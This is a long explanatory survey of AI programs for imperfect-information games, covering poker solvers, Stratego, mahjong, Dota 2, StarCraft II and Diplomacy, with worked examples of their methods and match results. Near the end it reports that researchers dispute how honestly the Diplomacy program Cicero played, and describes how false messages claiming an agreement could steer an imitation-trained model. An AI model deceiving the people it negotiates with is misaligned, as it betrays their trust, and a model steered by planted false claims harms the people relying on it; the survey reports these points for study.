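Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, demonstrate the problem with a coin. The first player sees how it landed and can either sell it or play on. On average, selling earns 50 cents if the coin shows heads and costs 50 cents if it shows tails. If the first player plays on, the second guesses heads or tails, winning a dollar from the first player for a correct guess and paying a dollar for a wrong one. The second player should guess heads 25% of the time. Playing on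 then earns the first player an average of $0.75 − $0.25 = 50 cents with heads and loses 50 cents with tails, the same as selling in each case.

If tails were the side that sells for a profit, the second player should guess heads 75% of the time instead. The guessing game would be the same, but the right guess also depends on what the first player could have made by selling.

A player who assumes that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far can be exploited. Suppose that in the blueprint the first player plays on three quarters of the time when the coin lands heads and half the time when it lands tails. When the first player plays on, the second player would conclude that heads has a 60% chance and guess heads every time. A first player who notices this can sell whenever the coin lands heads and play on whenever it lands tails, averaging 75 cents a game. The correct guessing strategy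 would hold that average to zero.

Safe subgame solving prevents this by letting the opponent in the calculation choose, for each hand they might hold, between entering the subgame and taking a fixed payoff equal to what that hand would earn against the blueprint. If a new strategy is worse than the blueprint against some hand, the opponent will enter with that hand, and the calculation will correct the weakness. The strict form guarantees that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint. Libratus used estimated payoffs, which weakened the guarantee but produced less cautious play. If the estimates are off by at most Δ, the result is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy available for those subgames.

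Libratus followed its blueprint in the first two betting rounds and solved a new subgame when it reached the third. From then on, it solved another each time the opponent bet, so it no longer had to round the bet to an amount in the blueprint. *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) reports that this method required too much computation for the early rounds because each calculation ran to the end of the hand.

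DeepStack, by a group from the University of Alberta and two Czech universities, did stop its search partway through a hand. Its neural network takes the size of the pot, the shared cards and both players' ranges (the probability of each hand a player could hold at that point), and estimates a value for every possible hand of each player. The ranges change while CFR is running, so the program has to run the network again on each pass. The team trained one network on 10 million random situations after the fourth shared card and another on a million after the third.

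DeepStack solved the current situation afresh before each action instead of storing a strategy for the whole game. It used its own range and the value the opponent could expect from each hand. Each solution took under five seconds on one graphics card. Moravčík and colleagues proved a limit on how exploitable this procedure can be, which depends on the network's error and the number of CFR passes. The proof doesn't cover the version that played people, because that version considered only a few bet sizes to act quickly.

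### The poker matches

DeepStack played 44,852 hands against 33 professionals from 17 countries in November and December 2016. It won by an average of 492 thousandths of a big blind per hand, more than four standard deviations above zero. With a statistical method that removes much of the luck of the cards, the estimate was 486 thousandths, more than 20 standard deviations above zero. Eleven players finished the requested 3,000 hands, and DeepStack beat ten of them by a statistically significant margin. It beat the eleventh by 70 thousandths per hand, which could have been luck.

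The result is very strong evidence that DeepStack was better than this group. But the players described themselves as professionals when they registered, two thirds of them didn't finish, and only the top three finishers received prizes. The paper's description of DeepStack as "expert-level" seems right.

In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four specialists in the two-player game, all ranked in the top ten, for a prize pool of $200,000. It finished $1,766,250 in chips ahead, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Top Poker Pros*, or $14.72 a hand (147 thousandths of a $100 big blind). Brown and Sandholm, in *Libratus* (2017), report a statistical significance of 99.98% and say the program beat each of the four individually. The margin is smaller than DeepStack's, but Libratus's opponents were better and had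 far more hands in which to look for weaknesses.

They did find gaps, which a third part of Libratus closed during the match. It recorded the professionals' bets that the blueprint had to round and calculated proper responses to the most important ones. Libratus used these bets to choose what to calculate, not to model the four players' habits, and the calculations brought it closer to equilibrium.

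DeepStack also played against local best response, which lost by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per hand. This is encouraging given the older programs' results, but a stronger opponent might still do better.

### DeepNash

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a ten-by-ten board and tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's rank stays hidden until it meets an enemy piece. Both players then see the two ranks, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. A poker program can list a value for every possible hand, but Stratego has far too many possible arrangements of pieces for that, so the poker methods don't work for it.

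DeepMind's DeepNash therefore did without search. It relied on self-play, which can get stuck in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, stopped this cycling by changing the reward to

r − η log(π(a)/π₀(a)) + η log(π′(a′)/π₀′(a′)).

Here r is the game's own reward, π(a) is the probability that the player chooses action a, and π₀(a) is that probability under a reference policy. The marked symbols are the same quantities for the opponent, and η sets the strength of the adjustment. A player loses reward for choosing an action more often than the reference does and gains whatever the opponent loses, so the game remains zero-sum. In this altered game, learning settles at a single point instead of cycling. That point becomes the new reference, and the process repeats.

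Perolat and colleagues illustrate the method with matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium, each player chooses heads half the time. The first stage starts from a reference of 99.9% heads and ends with one player at 89.6% heads and the other at 26.3%. Further stages bring both closer to 50%. The sequence provably converges to equilibrium in simple games like this one, but in Stratego a neural network only approximates each stage.

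In April 2022, DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on Gravon, an online games site, and placed third in both the yearly and all-time rankings. It also won over 97% of its games against earlier programs. Sokota and colleagues, who built the rival program Ataraxos, think the human result overstates DeepNash's strength. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the final 2022 ranking lists only 25 people. The opponents also didn't know they were playing a program, so they had no reason to look for a program's weaknesses. These critics have an interest in the comparison, but a later result supports them. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it beat it, including Pim Niemeijer.

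### General methods against specialised ones

Policy gradient methods are a general kind of reinforcement learning that adjusts a policy directly in the direction that raises its expected reward. Game theorists had mostly assumed that these methods needed specialised additions to handle hidden information. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, using five games, including a version of tic-tac-toe in which players can't see each other's marks. They wrote software that calculates exact exploitability for each game. The games have millions of decision points, far more than the small poker games in which researchers usually measure exact exploitability.

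Across more than 7,000 training runs, four specialised algorithms, including DeepNash's, failed to outperform three general policy gradient methods. One likely reason researchers had expected the specialised algorithms to do better is that they had run the general methods with settings suited to single-player problems, whereas games with hidden information need a stronger push towards randomness.

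MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* (2026) reports a stronger version of the finding, that the general methods scored better. The study tested neural networks that learn by playing, not programs like Libratus, which calculate a strategy during the game, so it doesn't show that poker researchers could have done without CFR. The division between general and specialised methods is also rather loose. Straka and colleagues, who built the Generals.io program, count DeepNash's algorithm as a policy gradient method too.

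One of the three general methods, magnetic mirror descent, came from an earlier paper by Samuel Sokota and others. At each decision it picks the new policy π that maximises

E[q(a)] − α KL(π, ρ) − β KL(π, π_old).

The first term is the expected value of the action. KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. The second term uses it to keep the policy near a reference ρ, which is often uniformly random, and the third uses it to keep the policy near the previous one. Together, these two terms reduce the cycling. Four of the six people who built Ataraxos, including Sokota, also worked on this study, and Ataraxos applies the same idea to a much larger game.

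### Ataraxos

Ataraxos has a setup network that arranges the pieces and a move network that gives a policy and a value for each position. Both learn from self-play, with strong damping and large updates early in training, then weaker damping and smaller updates later. When the team reduced the damping too quickly, the program improved fast at first but then became predictable, stopped learning and was often easy to exploit.

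A third network, the belief network, estimates which pieces the opponent has where. The team trained it on games that Ataraxos had played against itself, in which the true identities are available. It makes a search possible without a list of every arrangement:

1. The belief network samples possible identities for the hidden pieces, based on what the player has seen.
2. For each candidate move, the move network plays both sides forward from these samples for up to 40 moves, and the program averages the values of the positions it reaches.
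3. The program applies one step of magnetic mirror descent to the move network's probabilities, using the averages as q, and draws its move at random from the result.

For example, suppose the move network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, and the search values the second move 0.02 higher. Ataraxos used β = 0.02 and a much smaller α. If we ignore α, the new probabilities are proportional to the old ones multiplied by e^(q/β), where q is the search's value for the move, so the second move rises from 40% to about 64%. AlphaZero would usually play the move its search visited most. Ataraxos can't safely do this, because an opponent could learn to predict its moves.

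Search raised the program's rating from 2095 to 2218 in the team's internal tests. When they removed the third term of the formula, the rating fell to 1733, far below the move network's rating without search. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to the search adapting to peculiarities of its own move network, which it uses to simulate the opponent. With a crude belief model instead of the learned one, the search version scored 2148, so the learned beliefs probably helped, though not enormously. The search averaged about 1.26 seconds a move.

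Training cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices and used about 160 million games. The team estimates that training DeepNash cost $3 million to $4.5 million and used 5.5 billion games. The cost estimate depends partly on a DeepNash developer's memory of how long training took, but even with a large error, DeepNash would still have cost far more to train.

*Nature* published the work in October 2026. The main evidence is the 20-game series against Niemeijer, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. If the players were equal, the 16 decisive games could go 2^16 = 65,536 equally likely ways. Sixteen of those contain exactly one loss and one contains none, so the chance of doing this well is 17/65,536, or about 0.03%. Sokota and colleagues caution that the games were far from independent, partly because Niemeijer could adapt. Adapting should have helped him, so the dependence probably doesn't explain the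 score, but the exact probability isn't meaningful.

Ataraxos also won 38 and lost 2 of its 40 demonstration games at the 2025 world championship. Its opponents were any attendees who wanted to play, so the games tested it against more varied players, but not necessarily stronger ones. Ataraxos never played DeepNash. Sokota's team offered to arrange a match, but DeepMind replied that DeepNash's code no longer worked.

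Ataraxos mixes its strategies much as the river example suggests. It surrounds its flag with bombs in about two thirds of its setups, so an opponent can't assume the flag is either protected this way or exposed. Players said that its pieces were hard to read, and that it used some familiar bluffs sparingly while trying others that people consider far too risky. It also seemed unnaturally lucky to them. A well-balanced mixture of strategies might well look like luck to an opponent, whose guesses keep going wrong without an obvious pattern.

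The team built versions for three other games. One of them, Barrage Stratego, uses eight pieces a side and depends more on luck. The program played four 50-game series against three of the top four players, and it used search only in the last series.

| Barrage opponent (world rank) | Search | Won | Lost | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axel Hangg (4) | No | 29 | 17 | 4 |
| Sébastien Crot (3) | No | 36 | 12 | 2 |
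| Pim Niemeijer (1) | No | 26 | 21 | 3 |
| Pim Niemeijer (1) | Yes | 31 | 14 | 5 |

The first series against Niemeijer is inconclusive, because a player of equal strength would win at least 26 of 47 decisive games more than a quarter of the time. The result of the second series is much clearer, and by then Niemeijer had played 50 games against a similar program.

In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see everyone's cards except their own. Ataraxos set new records in it for two to five players. It averaged 24.86 points out of 25 with three players, and got a perfect score in 90% of games with three players and 58% with five. In *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which one player opposes a team of two, it beat the two leading programs over 10,000 deals each. Neither test involved human players, so the results show progress over earlier programs but not superhuman play.

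### Fog-of-war chess and Generals.io

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2026), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, present Obscuro, which they call the first superhuman program for the game. They report that it was significantly stronger than the best previous program and than human players, including the world's best. Like Libratus, Obscuro searches during play, but its search doesn't need to cover every position consistent with what both players know. Zhang and Sandholm also claim that fog-of-war chess has the most hidden information of any turn-based zero-sum game with a superhuman program, though Stratego probably now holds that record. Sokota and colleagues suggest using ideas from Obscuro to let their own search benefit from more computing time.

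The Generals.io program uses neither search nor a separate belief network. In the game, players expand across a grid and try to capture the enemy's base, seeing only their own territory and the cells next to it. Straka and colleagues trained the program for seven days on four graphics processors with an ordinary policy gradient method, giving it a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing for intermediate achievements. An untrained program moving at random almost never finds the enemy base on a full-sized map, so they started with the two bases a few cells apart and moved them further apart as the program improved.

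The program beat the strongest human players twice, by 189–67 and 32–18. Between equals, the first score would almost never happen, while the second would happen about 3% of the time, so it is weaker evidence that the program is better. Over two months on the public ladder, the program won 82% of its 1,069 games against people and 70% of its games against the highest-rated group.

The program seems to have learned to estimate the hidden base's location without being trained specifically to do so. Straka and colleagues divided the map into 64 patches and examined one attention head, a component of the network that weights some parts of its input more than others. After the two sides had met, but before the program had seen the base, the head gave the most weight to the correct patch 32% of the time, compared with 1.6% for random guessing. The test doesn't show whether the program's moves depend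 on this estimate, because the researchers observed the head without altering it.

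## More than two players, teams and real-time play

An equilibrium strategy can't lose on average in a two-player zero-sum game. This guarantee doesn't hold with three or more players, so the people who built programs for six-player poker and four-player mahjong needed a different aim. Team video games such as Dota 2 again have two sides with opposite interests, but a program has to act several times a second for most of an hour while seeing only part of the map.

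### Why equilibrium play stops being safe

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Brown and Sandholm, 2019) illustrates the problem with the lemonade-stand game. Each player picks a point on a ring at the same time, trying to be as far as possible from the others. Suppose there are three players, the ring is a clock face, and a player's score is the distance in hours to the nearest rival. If they stand at 12, 4 and 8, everyone scores 4 and nobody can do better by moving alone, so this is an equilibrium. The same is true of 1, 5 and 9, and of every other evenly spaced arrangement.

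If each player works out an equilibrium separately, the first might have 12–4–8 in mind and pick 12, the second might have 1–5–9 in mind and pick 1, and the third might pick 8. Each has followed some equilibrium, but the first two players score only 1 each. Their combined choices aren't an equilibrium, because the first player could have scored 3.5 by standing at half past four. Facebook AI noted when it announced the poker program Pluribus that a player in such a game can lose while playing an exact equilibrium strategy.

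In a two-player zero-sum game, all of a player's equilibrium strategies guarantee that player the same average result. So if the two players choose strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium.

Collusion causes a different problem. Suppose three players each show heads or tails, and anyone who differs from the other two pays each of them a dollar. If everyone chooses at random, everyone averages zero and nobody can gain by changing alone. But if two players secretly agree to show the same side, picked at random each round, the third loses a dollar a round on average, whatever the third player does.

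A player who can no longer win may still decide who does, which game players call kingmaking. Suppose that in a three-player game, C's last move decides whether A or B wins, and C scores the same either way. Both choices are compatible with equilibrium, so A can play perfectly and still lose because C holds a grudge.

Equilibria also become hard to find. Nobody knows an efficient method for finding one in two-player games that aren't zero-sum. Three-player zero-sum games are at least as hard, because any two-player game becomes zero-sum if we add a third player who makes no decisions and whose payoff offsets the other two players' combined payoff. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed to build a six-player poker program that consistently beat elite professionals, rather than one that played a particular equilibrium.

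### Pluribus

Pluribus plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Like Libratus, it starts from a blueprint that it computes by regret minimisation in self-play. It begins training by playing at random, so its first regrets come from very poor play. To reduce their influence faster, Brown and Sandholm multiplied the regrets from pass T by T during the early part of training. After 100 passes, the first pass has 1/5,050 of the total weight, compared with 1/100 if all passes count equally. Computing the blueprint took eight days on a single 64-core server, which would have cost about $144 to rent.

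Pluribus mostly follows the blueprint in the first of the four betting rounds and searches after that. Libratus searched to the end of the hand, which would take far too much computation with six players. Pluribus stops partway, so it needs a value for each position where it stops. With hidden information, that value depends on how everyone will play from there.

Brown and Sandholm use a version of rock-paper-scissors to explain the difficulty. The first player chooses secretly, and the second then replies. Suppose the first player looks one move ahead and assumes that the second will play each option a third of the time. Every choice then appears to be worth zero, so always playing rock looks as good as any other strategy. But the second player could switch to paper and win.

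Pluribus therefore lets each player choose among four ways of playing the rest of the hand from wherever the search stops: the blueprint, or a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising. An unbalanced strategy scores badly in this search because an opponent can choose the continuation that exploits it. Brown and Sandholm estimate that stopping the search early reduced the computation and memory by a factor of at least 100,000.

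The search also works out how Pluribus would act with every hand it could be holding, so that its bets don't give away its actual cards. Regret minimisation isn't guaranteed to reach an equilibrium with more than two players, and Pluribus's search isn't strictly safe even with two. Brown and Sandholm claimed only that the resulting strategy beats very good players.

In the main experiment, Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time, drawn from a pool of 13 who had each won more than $1 million at poker. It won an average of 4.8 big blinds per 100 hands, or $480 with a $100 big blind. Brown said in Science News' *Artificial intelligence has now pretty much conquered poker* that elite professionals hope to beat weaker players by about this much.

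These figures depend on a correction for luck called AIVAT. It applies wherever the probabilities are known, as they are for the deal of the cards and Pluribus's own random choices. For example, suppose Pluribus is equally likely to make a bet with an estimated value of $60 or a check with an estimated value of $20. The average is $40, so if Pluribus bets, AIVAT subtracts $20 from its result for the hand. These adjustments average zero even if the estimates are wrong, so they don't favour either side. They reduced the variance about ninefold, which is as useful as playing nine times as many hands.

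Even so, the result is fairly weak evidence on its own. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so a conventional 95% range runs from about −1 to 97. Brown and Sandholm tested only whether Pluribus was ahead (a one-tailed test) and found a 2.8% probability of a result this good by luck.

A second experiment supports it. Two well-known professionals, Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson, each played 5,000 hands against five copies of Pluribus. The program beat them by an average of 32 thousandths of a big blind per hand, with a standard error of 15. Luck alone would produce a result at least that good 1.4% of the time. Elias's loss was statistically significant, but Ferguson's wasn't. Together, the experiments are good evidence that Pluribus was stronger than the average professional it faced, but they don't show that it was better than every one of them.

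Some conditions probably helped the program. Everyone began each hand with exactly 100 big blinds, whereas stacks grow and shrink in an ordinary game. The organisers also asked the professionals to play four tables at once, which is common online but divides a person's attention. But the professionals had no time limit, could track one another's habits through fixed aliases, and knew which player was Pluribus. Brown and Sandholm withheld the code to protect online poker, so outside researchers couldn't test the program with uneven stacks.

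In Scientific American's *Humans Fold*, Michael Wellman, a computer scientist who wasn't involved in the work, said it had not been clear that the techniques from two-player poker would reach the highest level with six players. They may have succeeded partly because poker leaves little room for the failures described above. The rules forbid collusion, the copies of Pluribus had no way to recognise one another, and usually all but two or three players fold before the later rounds. The result is therefore weak evidence about games in which players are free to form alliances.

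### Suphx

A game of four-player Japanese mahjong has around 8 to 12 rounds, and players compete for final rank. A player with a big lead near the end may let the third- or fourth-placed player win a round to protect first place. The trailing players' results therefore depend partly on what suits the leader, and the points scored in a round are a poor reward for a learning program.

*Suphx* (Li, Koyamada et al., 2020) dealt with this by training a network on games between strong human players to predict the final reward from the rounds so far. The reward for round k is Φ(k) − Φ(k−1), where Φ(k) is the prediction after that round. If the prediction rises from 40 to 55 during a round, the program's reward is 15, even if it lost points. In one last-round position where the program had a large lead and a good hand, a version trained on round scores took a risk to win the round, while the version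 trained with the predictor discarded a safe tile and finished first.

Suphx, from Microsoft Research Asia, first learned to imitate strong players and then improved through self-play. At a typical decision, more than 10^48 arrangements of the hidden tiles are consistent with what a player can see, so it is hard to tell whether a good result came from a good move. Li and colleagues trained a version that could see every tile, then gradually removed the hidden tiles from its input until it used only what a player is allowed to see. In their tests, this produced a stronger program than ordinary self-play did with the same number of games.

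Suphx played 5,760 games on Tenhou, the most popular site for Japanese mahjong, and reached 10 dan, a rank that just over 100 people had ever achieved. Its "stable rank", a measure of long-run results, was 8.74, against 7.46 for human players who had reached 10 dan. Suphx finished first slightly more often than they did (29.3% of games against 28.0%) and last less often (18.7% against 20.5%).

Suphx played the full game, but not against the best opponents. Tenhou's top room admits only humans, so Suphx played in the room below. Li and colleagues compared its results with those of top players who had occasionally played in that room. They had to treat these players as one because none had played enough games there for a reliable rating. Suphx did better than the top players against this weaker field, which is only indirect evidence that it would beat them. A later program partly filled this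 gap. According to Zhang and colleagues, LuckyJ, from the Chinese company Tencent, also reached 10 dan and has defeated professional players.

### What real-time games add

In Dota 2, two teams of five players try to destroy the main building in each other's base, and each player controls one character, called a hero. A StarCraft II player gathers resources, builds a base and commands an army that may have hundreds of units. In both games, everyone acts at once, and players see only the areas near their own units and buildings.

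Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) built OpenAI Five, a program that plays Dota 2. Their paper, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives figures that show how much the game differs from a board game.

| Game | Options at each decision | Decisions in a game |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 35 | About 80 |
| Go | About 250 | About 150 |
| Dota 2 (OpenAI Five) | 8,000 to 80,000 on average, depending on the hero | About 20,000 |

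OpenAI Five has many options because each action has several parts: a type of action (up to 30), a unit to target (up to 189), a position relative to that unit (81) and a short delay (4). Multiplying these gives about 1.8 million combinations, although most are invalid or equivalent at any given moment. The network chooses each part separately, so it never has to list the combinations. A 45-minute game at 30 frames a second has 81,000 frames, and the program acts on every fourth one, so it makes about 20,000 decisions.

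Long games make it harder to learn which actions mattered. A program with discount factor γ effectively takes account of rewards over a period of about T/(1 − γ), where T is the time between decisions. For OpenAI Five, T is 0.133 seconds, so a γ of 0.9993 gives roughly three minutes. Berner and colleagues continued training a skilled version with longer periods, and it won more games as the period increased, up to the longest they tried, 12 minutes.

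OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II, each have a recurrent network and do not use search. The network carries information from one decision to the next, so its decisions can depend on things that are no longer in view.

### AlphaStar

Early programs trained by reinforcement learning alone made no significant progress on the full game of StarCraft II, as Vinyals and colleagues reported in *StarCraft II* (2017). A program that acts at random is very unlikely to build a working economy and army, so it rarely does anything worth reinforcing.

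AlphaStar therefore began by imitating people. According to *Minimax Exploiter* (2023), DeepMind used about a million recorded games and gave the network an input describing the first 20 buildings and units that the human player built. The same network could then imitate many openings, which gave later training more variety. *AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that imitation alone reached the level of the Gold league, well below Grandmaster, the top league, and that AlphaStar reached Grandmaster only when reinforcement learning started from human play.

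The next stage had to avoid the rock-paper-scissors cycles that can trap self-play. A StarCraft player who attacks very early may beat one who invests in a large economy, who beats one who builds a cautious defence, who in turn beats the early attacker. DeepMind's answer was a league, a growing population of current and past agents with three kinds of member:

- Main agents, which train against one another and the rest of the league, and which DeepMind wanted to make strong against everything.
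- Main exploiters, which train against the current main agents to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters, which train against the whole history of the league to find weaknesses that its members share.

An exploiter doesn't have to be a good all-round player. If it finds one early attack that beats a main agent, that attack stays in the league, and the main agent has to learn to stop it.

The league also gives an agent more games against the opponents it loses to most often. In a simple version of this rule, the league picks past opponents in proportion to how often they beat the agent. If an agent had three past opponents and lost 60% of its games against the first, 10% against the second and 5% against the third, it would play the first 80% of the time (60 out of 75). An agent that forgets how to beat an old strategy therefore soon faces that strategy again.

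It is unclear how much the main exploiters contributed. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a paper on a later StarCraft II program, points out that AlphaStar's main exploiters could rarely keep up with the main agent as training went on, and argues that the computing power could have been better used. But an exploiter's low win rate doesn't show whether the main agent has few weaknesses left or the exploiter needed more training. The TStarBot-X team trained its exploiters for longer, in a league that produced 583 agents and 25.7 million matches over 57 days, and those exploiters remained competitive.

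In January 2019, DeepMind revealed that AlphaStar had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch and Grzegorz Komincz, each by 5–0. Critics objected that AlphaStar could see all the visible parts of the map at once, while a human player has to move a camera around. They also objected that it could click with perfect precision and act in fast bursts, because its speed limit applied to the total number of actions over several seconds. Under a limit of 25 actions in five seconds, for example, a program can average 300 actions a minute and still make all 25 in a single second of a battle, a rate of 1,500 a minute. The matches also used only one of the game's three races, or playable factions.

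DeepMind retrained AlphaStar to use a camera, and Komincz beat this version in a live rematch. One game against a hastily trained program can't show how much AlphaStar's earlier, wider view had mattered, but after the loss, the 10–0 record was no longer enough to establish that AlphaStar had won through better strategy.

The next version, in the summer of 2019, had a camera view and stricter limits on how often it could act, and it played all three races. It played anonymously on the European online ladder against people who had agreed they might face it. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues report in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019) that it reached Grandmaster level with each race and rated above 99.8% of ranked players. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) calls it the first AI to reach the top league of a popular esport "without any game restrictions".

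That is a fair description of the rules, and the later version did remove or reduce the main advantages critics had objected to. But the claim also became smaller. The January version had won every game against two professionals, while the fairer one ranked in the top 0.2 percent of a public ladder that includes many amateurs. David Churchill, a computer scientist who runs StarCraft tournaments for programs, said it was not close to world-champion level. It lost one game to an army made up entirely of aircraft. Its opponents often didn't know they were playing a program, so they had little reason to look for weaknesses of this kind.

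### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 has ten players, but Brown and Sandholm point out that it counts as a two-player game in game theory. The five members of a team have the same objective and can communicate freely, so they can act as one player. An equilibrium strategy would therefore be safe, although self-play with a neural network isn't guaranteed to find one.

OpenAI Five uses five copies of one network, each controlling a hero. It learned almost entirely from self-play, with no imitation stage. It played its latest version in 80% of training games and older versions in the other 20%, more often those it had not been beating. Playing older versions guards against cycles, much as AlphaStar's league does, but without specialised exploiters.

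Each hero received rewards for more than winning. It earned 5 points for a victory, between 2.25 and 6 for each major enemy building its team destroyed, and a small amount for every unit of gold and experience it gained. It lost 1 point for dying. Early in the game, about 830 gold was worth as much as a victory. The rewards other than victory shrank as the game went on, so after 40 minutes the same gold was worth about an eighth as much. The program also subtracted the other team's average reward from each hero's, which made the rewards zero-sum.

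Teamwork depended on a parameter called team spirit, τ. If hero i's own reward is ρ(i) and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives

r(i) = (1 − τ) × ρ(i) + τ × ρ̄.

Suppose one hero earns 10 and the other four earn nothing, for an average of 2. With τ = 0.3, the first hero receives 7.6 and the others 0.6 each. With τ = 1, all five receive 2. OpenAI started at 0.3 and raised τ to 1 during training. Sharing everything trains each hero to maximize only the team's total, but early in training it makes it harder for a hero to learn which of its own actions helped, because it also receives rewards for things its teammates did.

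In a small experiment without the extra rewards, where the reward depended only on winning or losing, the program learned much more slowly but still consistently beat a hand-written opponent. The extra rewards didn't match winning perfectly. While investigating a bug, a member of the team found that setting 128 of the network's parameters to zero raised the program's win rate against the unmodified version to about 55%. Berner and colleagues think training had not found this improvement because it left the total reward about the same.

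Training lasted 180 days, spread over ten months, and at its peak used 1,536 graphics processors just to update the network. Meanwhile, Dota 2's publisher changed the game several times and OpenAI added new inputs and actions, so the team developed ways to transfer the trained network to each new version without starting again.

OpenAI Five had these results against professional teams and a group of well-known former players.

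| Date | Opponent | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming | 0 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Chinese Legends | 0 | 1 |
| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG | 2 | 0 |

OG were the reigning world champions, and OpenAI Five's win on April 13 was the first by an AI program over world champions at an esport. The 2–0 score is weak evidence by itself, since a team playing an equal opponent wins both games a quarter of the time. The program's 12 straight wins from October onwards are much stronger evidence, since a team would win 12 in a row against equal opponents only about once in 4,000 attempts. However, the program was changing throughout, and most of its opponents were weaker than OG.

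From April 18 to 21, OpenAI let the public play against the program. It won 7,215 of 7,257 games (99.4%), or 99.0% excluding the 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Only 29 of the 3,193 teams beat it, some more than once. That July, Brown and Sandholm wrote that people had learned to beat the Dota 2 and StarCraft programs as they gained experience, perhaps because the training methods don't guarantee an equilibrium. Few teams beat the program during the public event, but they had only four days to look for weaknesses.

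A second training run confirms that OpenAI Five was far from perfect play. OpenAI trained a new network, called Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game. After two months of training, with about a fifth of the computation used for OpenAI Five, Rerun won more than 98% of its games against the version that had beaten OG.

The most important restriction was that these matches used 17 heroes instead of Dota 2's usual 117. This reduced the number of abilities and combinations the program had to learn. It also changed the draft, in which the teams take turns choosing heroes before the game. Seventeen heroes give 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams, few enough for OpenAI Five to estimate its chance of winning with every one and choose its heroes by minimax. With 117 heroes, there would be more than 10^16. In the first game against OG, the program's estimated chance of winning rose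 from 53% to 65% after the humans' first choice. The program had only ever played this restricted version, which was unfamiliar to people who had spent years drafting from the full list.

OpenAI also removed several items that let a player control extra units. Hand-written rules, not the network, determined which items to buy and which abilities to improve. This may have limited the program's strength, but it left the network with less to learn. The program's average reaction time was 217 milliseconds, slightly faster than the roughly 250 typical for people in laboratory tests. Like the first AlphaStar, it received all the visible information at once, while a human has to move around the map and click to find it. Berner and colleagues believed this made little difference to the results.

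OpenAI also tested whether the program could learn more heroes. Training with 80 heroes was about 20% slower, but the test covered only early training, long before the program reached professional level. OpenAI shut OpenAI Five down on April 22, nine days after the match with OG, and Rerun trained under the same restrictions. The match results are good evidence of superhuman play in the 17-hero game, but neither program played the full game.

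## Negotiation and broken promises in Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe before the First World War. Unlike poker, where the rules forbid players to team up, it requires players to find allies to do well, but the rules don't make allies keep their promises. Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, was the first program to play the full game, including the conversation between players, at the level of strong human players. Researchers still disagree about how honestly it played.

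*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Brown, Dinan and colleagues, 2022) sets out the rules. Seven players command armies and fleets on a map of 75 regions, 34 of which are supply centres, and a player who controls 18 centres wins outright. Each turn, the players negotiate privately in pairs and then all submit their orders at once. A unit can hold its position, move, or support another unit, including another player's. An army that attacks another army alone fails, because equal strength produces a standoff, but it succeeds if a neighbour's army supports it. The neighbour can promise support and then order something different, and the attacker finds out only when everyone's orders appear.

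Most games end without an outright winner. In the league that Cicero entered, play stopped after the game year 1908, and each player's share of the score was proportional to the square of their number of centres. If the players finish with 10, 8, 6, 5, 3, 2 and 0 centres, the squares add up to 238, so the leader gets 100/238, or 42%, and the player with two centres gets less than 2%. The shares always total 100%, but any two players can both gain at the expense of the other five.

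### Why self-play is not enough

As in the lemonade-stand game, players who follow different equilibria can do badly together. Self-play can cause the same problem in any game that rewards cooperation, because copies of a program may converge on conventions that no human shares.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a self-play program that was superhuman at two-player versions of Diplomacy. Even without conversation, it did poorly in games with several people because it had not learned what human players expect of an ally. Language makes this problem worse. In earlier experiments, programs that learned to negotiate with each other did well at their task, but in a language that people couldn't interpret.

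Imitating people avoids this problem, but a model that does so can be misled by false claims of agreement. In one position, a model trained on human games gave England a 94% chance of sending an army to Norway. Then Russia sent the message "Thanks for agreeing to convoy your army to Bel this turn!", although England had agreed to nothing. The model now gave England an 85% chance of sending the army to Belgium, as Russia wanted. In human games, people usually write such messages after a real agreement, so the model had learned to treat the message as a sign of one. Any player who noticed this could have used false messages to steer the program.

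### Human-anchored planning

Cicero's planning method, called piKL, combines imitation with a calculation of what each order is worth. It gives an order a a probability proportional to

τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ).

Here τ(a) is the imitation model's estimate of the probability that a human would choose order a, Q(a) is the order's expected value, and λ sets how close the result stays to human play.

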